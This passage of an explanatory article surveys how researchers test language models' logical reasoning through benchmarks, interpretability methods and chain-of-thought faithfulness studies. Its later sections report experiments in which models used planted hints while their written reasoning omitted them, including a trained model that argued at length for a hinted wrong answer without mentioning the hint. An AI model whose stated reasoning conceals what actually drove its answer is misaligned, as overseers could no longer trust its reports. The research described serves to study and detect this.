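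Results from 2026 are mixed, and much depends on the kind of reasoning:

- **Classic tests of human bias.** *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found. These tests are famous, however, and the models may have met the answers in training.
- **Syllogisms with written reasoning.** *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told to reason step by step and to ignore plausibility. They often wrote something that looked like logic and ended at the believable answer anyway.
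- **Conclusions that new information can overturn.** *DERELAB* (2026) reports a significant bias towards earlier beliefs in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, with GPT-5.1 among the models affected. GPT-5-mini recognised that new evidence weakened a conclusion 95% of the time but gave the correct revised answer only 20% of the time. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, may even err in the opposite direction. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 20 arguments in each of ten patterns. The models were nearly perfect on modus ponens and modus tollens, but they also accepted almost every argument that takes a false statement and infers a conditional beginning with it. One such argument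 is that 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is parked outside. Textbook logic allows this step because it counts any conditional with a false antecedent as true, but hardly anyone would say it in conversation. Even when told to judge by plausibility and common sense, the two OpenAI models in the study matched textbook logic about as often as they matched everyday judgement.

Content swayed these models very little on such items, which is encouraging if they are meant to apply textbook rules. But the ten patterns did not include affirming the consequent or denying the antecedent. The study also shows that an examiner must choose the standard before the test, since the same answer about the blue car is right by one standard and wrong by the other.

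### Changing a familiar problem

A model may do well on a published test because it has seen the questions, or many like them. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) check for this by changing the logic of existing problems. They take a version of each problem in logical notation and change one operator, so that "or" becomes "and", or "to the right of" becomes "to the left of". A solver, a program that works out what follows, computes the new answer. A language model then rewrites the affected English sentence, and people check a sample of the rewrites.

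The test covered seven open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. When the edits left the right answer unchanged, overall accuracy barely moved. Gemma3-27B, for example, went from 81% to 82% on FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday English. Yet 16% of its answers to the edited problems switched between right and wrong after one edit, and 27% after two. Accuracy stayed level because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Any model that partly guesses on hard problems would switch some answers, but a model that consistently applied the right rules wouldn't.

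Single edits that changed the right answer lowered accuracy on FOLIO by between 4.7 and 29.3 points, while edits that preserved the answer moved it by less than 6 points either way. The models gave the old answer to the new problem from 16% of the time for Qwen3-4B to 42% for Llama3-8B. FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and unknown), so a model that picked its wrong answers at random would give the old one in about half of its errors. The repeated answers therefore may not be a sign of memorisation. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute Qwen's drop to difficulty with the reasoning, because it so rarely returned to the old answer.

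Another way to test for dependence on wording is to keep the logic and change the language. In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same problems in English and in several formal notations. On a scale from 0 to 1, Flan-T5-large scored 0.688 in English and 0.278 in standard logical notation. The smaller Flan-T5 did better in a compact notation made mostly of plus and minus signs (0.350) than in English (0.126). A system with a general rule should do equally well in every notation it can read, but these models had only 144 training problems in each notation and may have scored poorly because they couldn't read it. The figures are also rough, since there were only 61 test problems.

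### What a clean score proves

Suppose a model answers 300 questions and gets them all right. If its true error rate is $p$ and the questions are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. For an error rate of 1% this comes to $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. A model with a higher error rate would therefore produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Statisticians say in such a case that the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ questions without an error, the limit is

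$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Questions, all answered correctly | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

By this measure, many published results are weaker evidence than they appear. GPT-4o's perfect score on the step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" rests on 60 items, so its error rate could still be nearly 5%. A perfect score on one pattern with one kind of content rests on only 20 items, so the error rate could be one in seven or eight. If 300 questions are divided equally among the four conditional forms, each form gets 75, and a perfect score on one form only limits its error rate to 3.9%. A single mistake in all 300 raises the overall limit to about 1.6%.

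The limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. If an examiner makes 300 items by changing the nouns in one sentence, the items are not really independent, and a system that makes no errors about little yellow cubes may still make them about insurance contracts. The limit also doesn't hold when someone searches for inputs that cause a failure. Lean's kernel would very probably have passed a test of 300 ordinary proofs in June 2026, but the people who broke it that summer used inputs that no ordinary mathematician would write. Even when the limit holds, a 1% error rate allows up to 10,000 errors a day in a system that makes a million inferences a day.

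### Plus, quus and the next question

Even if a system makes no errors on a large sample, Kripke's quus function gives a reason to doubt that this identifies its rule. Quus agrees with addition until one of the numbers reaches 57, and then always gives 5. A similar rule for logic, "quodus ponens", could license the same steps as modus ponens when the premises mention fewer than 57 objects, and the opposite conclusion when they mention 57 or more. Tests with fewer than 57 objects can't distinguish the two rules. A test with 57 or more would expose quodus ponens, but could miss a rule whose exception begins at 5,700.

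Kripke set out his argument in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but his sceptic asks what fact about a person's past shows that they meant addition by "plus" and not quus. It doesn't help to answer that the person had learned a general procedure, such as counting two heaps together, because they may have meant something by "count" that also has an exception for large heaps. The same problem arises for any further instruction. It also arises when we ask a model to name its rule, because a system that followed quodus ponens could also output "I use modus ponens".

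The simplest explanation of a set of answers isn't always the true one, even though no test could support a general conclusion without some preference for simplicity. Scientists use this preference all the time to choose between theories, and it is the common-sense reason to prefer addition to quus until there is evidence for quus's cut-off. But in Chan and colleagues' four valid examples, a single copying procedure accounts for every conclusion, while logic needs several different rules. An examiner who had only those four answers and always preferred the simpler explanation would decide that even a proof checker was copying, and would need the question about Sam's dinner to correct the mistake.

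Exceptions with an arbitrary cut-off also occur in real systems, as with the overflowing counter in Lean. Testing could have revealed that fault only if someone had pushed the count past its maximum, but anyone reading the code could have seen the cut-off. Evidence from inside a system can rule out explanations that fit all its answers so far, and can show that more than one process is at work. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites research on the inner workings of language models which found that they learn content-independent ways of reasoning, but that these are entangled with what the models know about the world.

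## Can examiners find the rule inside a neural network?

An examiner with white-box access can record a network's activations while it works on a problem, and can also change them to see how this affects the answer. A problem from *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the three main ways researchers do this. A language model has to continue the text "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is". The right continuation is "True", because B is false.

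### Probing, patching and ablation

Probing is a way to find out whether a piece of information, such as the validity of an argument, is present in a model's activations.

1. Run the model on many valid and invalid arguments and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a small separate program, the probe, to predict from those numbers whether each argument was valid.
3. Try the probe on arguments it has not met.

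The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used probes to look for things like sentence length and grammatical categories.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. If a cook always switches on the kitchen light together with the oven, you can tell from a thermometer in the oven whether the light is on, even though the oven doesn't need the light. It is also better to keep probes simple, because a complicated probe could compute validity itself from whatever trace the premises have left in the activations.

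Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. It needs two prompts that differ in one fact and have opposite answers.

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the activations at one layer and one word.
2. Change "B is False" to "B is True", so that the right answer becomes "False".
3. Run the model on the changed prompt, but overwrite the activations at that layer and word with the saved ones.
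4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards "True".

Chen and colleagues measure the movement with the gap between two probabilities:

$$\text{PD} = P(\text{True}) - P(\text{False})$$

Suppose the changed prompt gives "True" a probability of 0.1 and "False" 0.9, and the patch moves these to 0.7 and 0.3. The gap goes from −0.8 to 0.4, a shift of 1.2. A shift that large shows that the saved activations carried the difference between the prompts and that later layers used it, but not what those layers calculated.

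A shift of zero can be misleading. Language models process text from left to right, so if the formula for C comes before the facts, the activations at the formula are identical in both runs. Patching them therefore changes nothing, even though the model still needs the formula. Chen and colleagues point out that this zero results from how the test works.

Ablation removes part of a network's activity. Setting activations to zero may disrupt the network just because zero is an unusual value for them, so researchers often substitute an average instead. If the answers then go wrong, the removed part may have been necessary for correct answers, or removing it may have caused general damage. To distinguish these, a careful examiner also removes some unrelated parts for comparison and checks whether the model can still do unrelated tasks. If the answers stay the same, the part may have been irrelevant,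 or another part may have done the same job.

### Addition on a circle

Examiners usually aim to find a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. The best-known success involves a small network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. People add modulo 12 when they work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

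The network was a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the design used for language models. It had four attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, followed by 512 neurons. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training, memorised them, and only much later began to answer nearly all the others correctly. Nanda and colleagues found that it had arrived at this method:

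1. Turn each number into an angle and store the angle's sine and cosine. The angle for $a$ is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number, called a frequency.
2. Combine the two angles with the school identities for adding angles. If the angles are $x$ and $y$, one of these identities is
$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
3. Give every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.
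4. Repeat this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The right answer scores 1 because its angle is a whole number of turns. Every other answer scores lower because 113 is prime. One frequency would be enough in theory, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998. With $k = 35$, the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores across frequencies clearly separates it from the right answer.

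The evidence for this account comes from reading the network and from ablation. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for most of the activity, and five terms of the form in step 3 account for 95% of the variation in the output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five made it perform slightly better, which suggests that the part the account leaves out is mostly noise.

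This comes close to a complete audit of a learned rule. The researchers identified the procedure, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can check on paper that it is sound. By looking inside the network, they also found that the circuit was forming well before the network's answers on unseen pairs improved. Between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the training data, the error on those pairs stayed flat, but the network's error with only the five frequencies left in place was already falling.

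The example has limits as a model for audits, though. Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. They also knew the right answer for every possible input, so anyone worried about a quus-like exception in this network could have tested all 12,769 pairs.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with sums modulo 59 and found that a similar network can compute them by a different method. One network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the clock. Another, whose attention was fixed to give every position the same weight, used a method they call the pizza.

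The pizza method is easiest to follow on a twelve-hour dial. The two numbers to be added are points on the rim, and the method uses the point halfway between them, inside the circle. For 1 and 3, which add up to 4, that point lies in the direction of 2, as it does for 0 and 4. For 10 and 6, which also add up to 4 on the dial, it lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite 2. All the pairs that add up to 4 therefore have their halfway points on one line through the centre, and the network can find the sum by working out which line is nearest to the halfway point.

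The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The halfway point of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The scores for an answer $c$ show the weakness exactly:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

On the twelve-hour dial, the clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair of numbers. The pizza method gives the right answer a score of 1 if the two numbers are equal, 0.71 if they are three hours apart and 0 if they are six hours apart. The network compensates for the low scores by using several circles with the numbers in a different order on each, so that a pair that lies opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

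Both networks had perfect accuracy, so their final answers could not have distinguished them. Zhong and colleagues told them apart by looking at the scores behind the answers. When they kept only one circle in the second network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula accounted for 75%. An examiner who knew only about the clock might well have attributed the remaining 25% to noise and reported the wrong algorithm.

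Zhong and colleagues also found networks that seemed to mix the two methods. Only 34% of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later. So researchers fully understand a few of the networks that solve this very simple problem, but not most of the networks in this study.

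How much the difference matters depends on how abstractly the examiner describes the rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies networks of this kind. If so, the clock and the pizza could count as two ways of carrying out one rule. That description is enough for an examiner who only wants to know whether the sums are right, but predicting which sums will go wrong first if the network is damaged requires the more detailed one, because the pizza is weak on opposite pairs and the clock isn't.

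The clock and pizza algorithms are in different networks, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports that several circuits in one network can explain the same behaviour equally well. This could happen if a network contains two copies of a mechanism. Either copy reproduces the behaviour when the examiner removes everything else, so each passes the test for being the circuit. An examiner who finds only one copy has a correct account of part of the network, but may wrongly expect that removing that copy will stop the behaviour. Examining a network's internals rules out many of the explanations that fit its answers, but can leave more than one.

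### Eleven logical rules in four language models

Chen and colleagues applied these methods to four language models with 7 to 14 billion weights: two sizes of Qwen3, a Llama-3.1 and a Mistral. They wrote 20,000 pairs of prompts like the one about A, B and C, based on 11 rules of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The rules include double negation and De Morgan's law, under which "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B". About half the problems needed one step and the rest needed two. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

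The study describes four mechanisms.

- Staged computation: averaging out the facts does most harm in the early layers, averaging out the formula does most harm in the middle layers, and averaging out the question does most harm in the late ones. The order stayed the same when the prompt gave the facts last.
- Information transmission: patching has most of its effect at the words that close each part of the prompt, such as the "False" in "B is False".
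- Fact retrospection: in the middle layers, the effect of patching moves from the truth value itself to the place where the formula mentions the variable. On harder problems the late layers go on depending on the original facts as well.
- Specialised attention heads: some heads concentrate on the commas between clauses, some gather information within a clause, and some link the question or the formula back to the truth values.

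The evidence for the last of these is strongest in Qwen3. In the 14-billion-weight version, averaging out the 64 most important fact-retrieval heads moved the probability gap by 0.74 towards the wrong answer. Averaging out 64 heads from outside the three groups moved it by 0.04 in the other direction. The results are much less clear in other models. Llama's accuracy fell to about the same level whichever of the three groups the researchers removed, and Mistral did badly even when they removed heads outside the groups, which is consistent with general damage to the model.

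Chen and colleagues analysed only problems where a model had answered both versions correctly. Qwen3 did so for about 75% of the pairs when the facts came first, but Llama and Mistral did so for only 35% to 40%. A model that guessed "True" or "False" at random would get both right a quarter of the time. The samples for Llama and Mistral therefore probably include many lucky guesses, which may partly explain why their results are blurred.

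The four mechanisms describe only successful runs, so they leave out the failures, which an auditor would most like to explain. On problems built around "A and not A", which is false whatever A is, Qwen3-8B was right 64% of the time when the facts came first and 49% when they came last. The larger Qwen3 did no better on these problems, although it got every De Morgan problem right. Something other than a sound rule must have produced many of the answers to the contradiction problems.

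It is also unclear whether the models reason with the 11 rules. A model given that A is true and B is false can work out "not A or not B" by replacing each letter with its truth value. It doesn't need De Morgan's law, which replaces one formula with another. The study therefore shows where and when these models evaluate such formulas, but not that they have the laws the problems are named after. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell when the neurons between the attention layers matter, but not what operation those neurons carry out.

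Modus ponens isn't among the 11. But Hong and colleagues (2024), whom Chen and colleagues cite, studied chains of "if" statements in Mistral and two Gemma models. They found four kinds of attention head, which locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and settle the answer.

### Two directions out of 4,096

Kean and Boix-Adsera's 10,720 test items include modus ponens, modus tollens and both fallacies. Kean and Boix-Adsera showed that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B judge such arguments almost perfectly, then looked for the smallest part of the activations that could support the judgement.

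At each word, a layer of Qwen3-8B passes on 4,096 numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A subspace of rank 2 is a flat sheet through that space, and a subspace of rank 1 is a line. The researchers replaced every activation $h$ with its nearest point on such a sheet or line:

$$h \mapsto \mu + UU^{\top}(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation on unrelated text, and the columns of $U$ are the directions to keep. For example, suppose $\mu$ is (1, 1), $h$ is (4, 3) and we keep only the horizontal direction. The activation differs from the average by 3 horizontally and 2 vertically. The formula keeps the 3 and discards the 2, giving (4, 1). To ablate the subspace instead, they replaced $UU^{\top}$ with $I - UU^{\top}$, which keeps only the difference from the average that lies outside the subspace. In the example, this gives (1, 3).

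They found $U$ with a training procedure that adjusted the directions until the model with the projection gave nearly the same output probabilities on the logic items as the untouched model. The goal was to preserve the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They applied the projection at every word, let the remaining layers run as usual, and repeated the search with different ranks at 15 depths.

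The required rank generally fell with depth. A rank of 2 was enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and a rank of 1 was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. The results below are averages over the two models at those layers, on three sets of arguments that the search had not used.

| Task | Untouched model | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging conditional arguments | 97–99% | 96–99% | 50–51% (chance) |
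| Facts, memory, arithmetic and similar tasks | Normal | At or below chance | Almost unchanged |

The effect held for nonsense words and for phrasings not used in the search. Removing the subspace barely changed the models' ordinary text prediction, so the loss of logic wasn't a sign of general damage.

Kean and Boix-Adsera tested whether the subspace's two directions have nothing to do with logic and simply control the choice between 1 and 2, the digits the models answered with. They used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, labelled 1 and 2 in one version and A and B in another. If the subspace controlled the digits, removing it would have spoiled the 1 and 2 version. At the selected layers it didn't. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing that layer's logic subspace reduced the score on the 1 and 2 version to zero and left the A and B version unaffected. The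 test can therefore detect a subspace that controls the digits, and it found one only near the output.

However, the logic items themselves always had the same labels, so the experiment doesn't rule out a subspace that holds something like "answer 1 to this kind of question". Asking for A or B on the logic items, or making 1 mean "invalid", would test this directly.

### Does the subspace hold the procedure or the verdict?

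Kean and Boix-Adsera describe what they found as a "core machinery for logic", but it is a single number. A single number can represent "valid" or "invalid", though it's hard to see how it could represent a conditional, a second premise and a way of comparing them.

The design of the experiment makes the modest reading more plausible. Keeping only the subspace at layer 22 leaves the earlier layers untouched. Those layers could finish evaluating the argument and pass on only the result. The later layers would then answer correctly with the subspace and fail without it, as they did in the experiment.

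Probes on the same models support the same conclusion. Of the four conditional forms, only affirming the antecedent and denying the consequent are valid. A linear probe can't compute validity from two separate signals, one for "antecedent or consequent" and one for "affirms or denies". Whatever weights it uses, the two valid combinations have the same average score as the two invalid ones, so no threshold can separate them. If a linear probe can read validity from the activations, the network must already have combined the two signals. Kean and Boix-Adsera's probes read validity almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma, close to where the small subspaces appear.

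Some of the evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that the subspace holds only a verdict of valid or invalid. A plot of the subspace in Qwen separates valid arguments from invalid ones, but a plot of two directions in Gemma shows clusters that match the logical forms, with modus ponens and modus tollens in different places although both are valid. The projection also leaves one or two numbers at each word of the prompt, which later layers could still combine. Both interventions also disrupted performance on a separate test of longer deductions about invented categories. Removing the subspace may therefore have removed something that those deductions share with single conditionals, but keeping only the subspace was not enough to carry them out.

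The subspace looks more like a late stage of the judgement, or its result, than like the rule. Examiners could test this by patching the subspace's contents from a valid modus ponens into an affirmation of the consequent, and then into a denial of the antecedent. If the model classifies both arguments as valid and nothing else changes, the patch transferred a verdict of validity.

A verdict is still useful for an audit, because an examiner who can read it might be able to tell what a model has concluded before it produces a word. But the same verdict could come from a sound rule or from a procedure with an exception, like quodus ponens. To find out which, the examiner would have to work through the earlier layers, where the rank is higher and nobody has yet described the steps these two models take.

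### From a mechanism to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* how an examiner who understands a network's mechanism can turn that understanding into a guarantee that covers all inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

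The network's one attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 63 gets about 40 times as much weight as 60. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

A proof here consists of a program and an argument. The program takes the network's weights and computes a number. The argument, which people write and check once, shows that for any weights this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. One such program runs the network on every sequence and gives its exact accuracy, but this is infeasible for larger networks because the number of sequences grows too quickly.

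Knowing the mechanism permits shortcuts. For example, the network is certain to get the sequence 50, 20, 30, 40 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, because attention blends the numbers it copies in a predictable way. The simpler sequences contain the largest number (50), the last number (40) and at most one other, as in 50, 20, 20, 40. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with up to three different numbers. Other shortcuts treat parts of the network as negligible. A proof must assume that those parts always take the values that do the most harm, rather than ignore them or replace them with an average as in ordinary ablation.

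| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also assume the worst about small parts | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and still guarantees more than 95% accuracy. Unlike a perfect score on 300 test questions, this guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of questions, and no hidden exception can push accuracy below the stated figure. It still allows errors on nearly 790,000 sequences, though the actual number is far smaller.

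Proofs of this kind also offer a way round the problem of rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a checking program that takes a neural network's weights and a proposed explanation of the network, and returns a worst-case bound. A poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, but it can't lead to a false guarantee, just as a faulty search procedure in LCF can't produce a false theorem. If two circuits explain a behaviour equally well, an examiner can use either, since both bounds will be true. The paper names two later studies in the same line of work, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

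The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Every layer contains small, unexplained irregularities. In practice these mostly don't add up to anything, but there is no short explanation of why, so the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. If each of ten layers could double the error it receives, the proof has to allow for an error 1,024 times the original. The problem appeared even in these tiny networks. When the researchers simplified the matrices behind the attention pattern one at a time, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

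Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of what typically happens. That could extend the method to larger networks, but it would no longer rule out rare exceptions. Based on their stated dimensions, the networks in the study have 8,320 weights, and Qwen3-8B has about a million times as many. The networks also lack the layers of neurons that most transformers have between attention layers.

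The method also needs a formal statement of what counts as a right answer, and better mathematics wouldn't remove the difficulty of giving one for a language model. "The largest of four numbers" is such a statement, and so is "valid" for an argument already written in logical notation. But when an argument is in ordinary English, someone first has to decide what form it has, which is the hard part for "Clinton is a lame duck".

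## Does a model's written reasoning show the rules it used?

Kean and Boix-Adsera's models had to answer with a single digit, so the only trace of how they reached it was in their activations. Many current models write a chain of thought before answering, and anyone who can see it can check it for a bad rule. What the reader learns depends on whether each written step is valid and whether the steps produced the answer, and either can be true without the other.

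Suppose a model knows that if a shop is open, its lights are on, and it must decide whether a particular shop is open. It writes "The lights are off, so the shop is closed" and answers "closed". The step is valid, but if the prompt also contained a note giving the answer as "closed", the model may have copied the note. Another model writes "The lights are on, so the shop is open" and answers "open". This step is invalid because it affirms the consequent. But if the model used this step to reach its answer, the text is faithful, and an auditor can find the faulty rule by reading it.

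A reader can judge the validity of written reasoning from the text alone, and a proof checker can do so once someone has translated the steps into logical notation. Faithfulness is harder to judge because it also depends on what happened inside the model.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* includes a clear case of a model describing one rule and applying another. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59 without writing out any working. Researchers traced the calculation through the network and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

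The two paths together are enough to get the right answer. Suppose one path estimates that the sum is between 88 and 97, and the other finds that it ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so the sum must be 95.

The difference matters because the two methods produce different errors. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry gets 85, while a bad estimate could lead to 85 or 105. Adding 32 and 54 requires no carrying, so the school method can't fail in this way, but an estimate can still be off by ten. An examiner who trusted the model's description might test only sums that involve carrying and miss errors in other sums.

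Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head". For the same reason, a model could describe its logical reasoning the way a textbook would.

However, this explanation came after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it would have had that line as input when it produced the final number, and might well have used it. The case shows that a model can misdescribe its own rule even when its answer is right, but not that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable. To test whether it is, researchers need cases where they already know something that influenced the answer.

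### Giving the model a hint

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that created such cases to test two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Add a hint to the question. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, another hid the answer in fake metadata, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints were right and others were deliberately wrong.
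3. Keep the cases where the model used the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and R1 in 39%. For prompts that included the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The texts that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

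Anthropic then trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In one example, the model has to choose which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. The pattern that needs correcting is "choose the answer the hint points to", but a reader of the argument would conclude that the model has mistaken beliefs about fish and might try to correct those instead.

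Further training on difficult mathematics and coding problems helped only a little. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

The figures of 25% and 39% are a baseline for two models from early 2025, and later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an average of 69.7% on a newer group of models, ranging from 35.5% for one type of hint to 79.4% for another. The result also depends on how mentions are identified. For hints that invite the model to agree with somebody's opinion, a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge found a mention in 53.9% of cases, while an automatic check based on text patterns found one in 97.3%. This gap makes it risky to compare percentages across studies that use different judges.

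### What an omitted hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to how researchers interpret these results. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, they argue that a chain of thought may be incomplete without being unfaithful. An answer depends on a huge number of small calculations across the network, and most of them can't fit into a few paragraphs of English.

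The researchers first repeated the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with written reasoning that didn't mention the hint. The researchers then applied two other tests to that reasoning.

- **Deleting the text.** They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. This happened for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% in one.
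- **Unlearning a step.** They retrained the model to unlearn one written step and then asked the question with no chain of thought. If the answer changed, the step corresponded to something the model relied on. In the smallest model, at least half of the texts they could test contained such a step.

Google's Gemma model did better on the deletion test than on the unlearning test, and the smallest model did the reverse, so the two tests don't measure the same thing.

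A third experiment separates the effect of the hint from the effect of the text, much as activation patching does with a network's internal values. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer. The "old text" is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and the "new text" is the reasoning it wrote when given the hint, which it did not mention.

$$\text{direct effect} = p(\text{hint, old text}) - p(\text{no hint, old text})$$

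$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{no hint, new text}) - p(\text{no hint, old text})$$

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint while keeping the old text raises the probability to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. Using the new text without the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, so the indirect effect is 0.30. The new text therefore affects the answer more than the hint does directly, even though the text never mentions the hint.

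Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero in all three models and on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata revealed the answer, but generally smaller with a subtler hint, in which black squares marked the suggested option.

This is good evidence that a chain of thought is not always added after the model has settled on an answer. But a text can affect an answer without reporting what produced that answer. In the cancer example, the written argument may well have made "fish" more likely, and this method would then detect an indirect effect. The argument would still not explain why the model argued for fish and not for obesity, which an auditor needs to know to identify the rule the model applies.

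### Asking more than once

If a text omits a hint because it is a short summary, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore took 128 samples for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. If one of ten samples mentions the hint and an examiner reads five of them, the examiner has a one-half chance of finding the mention.

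With the professor hint, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at 16 samples, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra samples made little difference to any of the three models with the metadata and black-square hints.

A figure of 0.9 can come from a low rate of mentions per sample. If every question had the same rate, 13% would be enough, since $1 - 0.87^{16}$ is about 0.89, and someone who read a single chain of thought would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava recognise that the measure might only be selecting the occasional faithful sample. They reply that the curves for different hints would then have similar shapes, whereas some rise steeply and others stay flat. But hints that differ only in how often they are mentioned could also produce that pattern. If one sample in a thousand mentions a hint, the chance of finding a mention in 16 samples is under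 2%, so the curve for that hint would look flat.

Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Agreement can still be high because most texts don't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the deletion and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

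When a chain of thought omits a hint that the model used, a reader can't assume the text lists everything that mattered, though the text may still be related to the answer. It therefore helps an examiner with black-box access to run the same question many times, because a factor that one text leaves out may appear in another.

### When a model needs to write things down

Anthropic acknowledged that its quiz questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning. A model can copy a hinted letter in one step, just as Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. If a hint takes several steps to decode, though, the model may need to write them down to use it.

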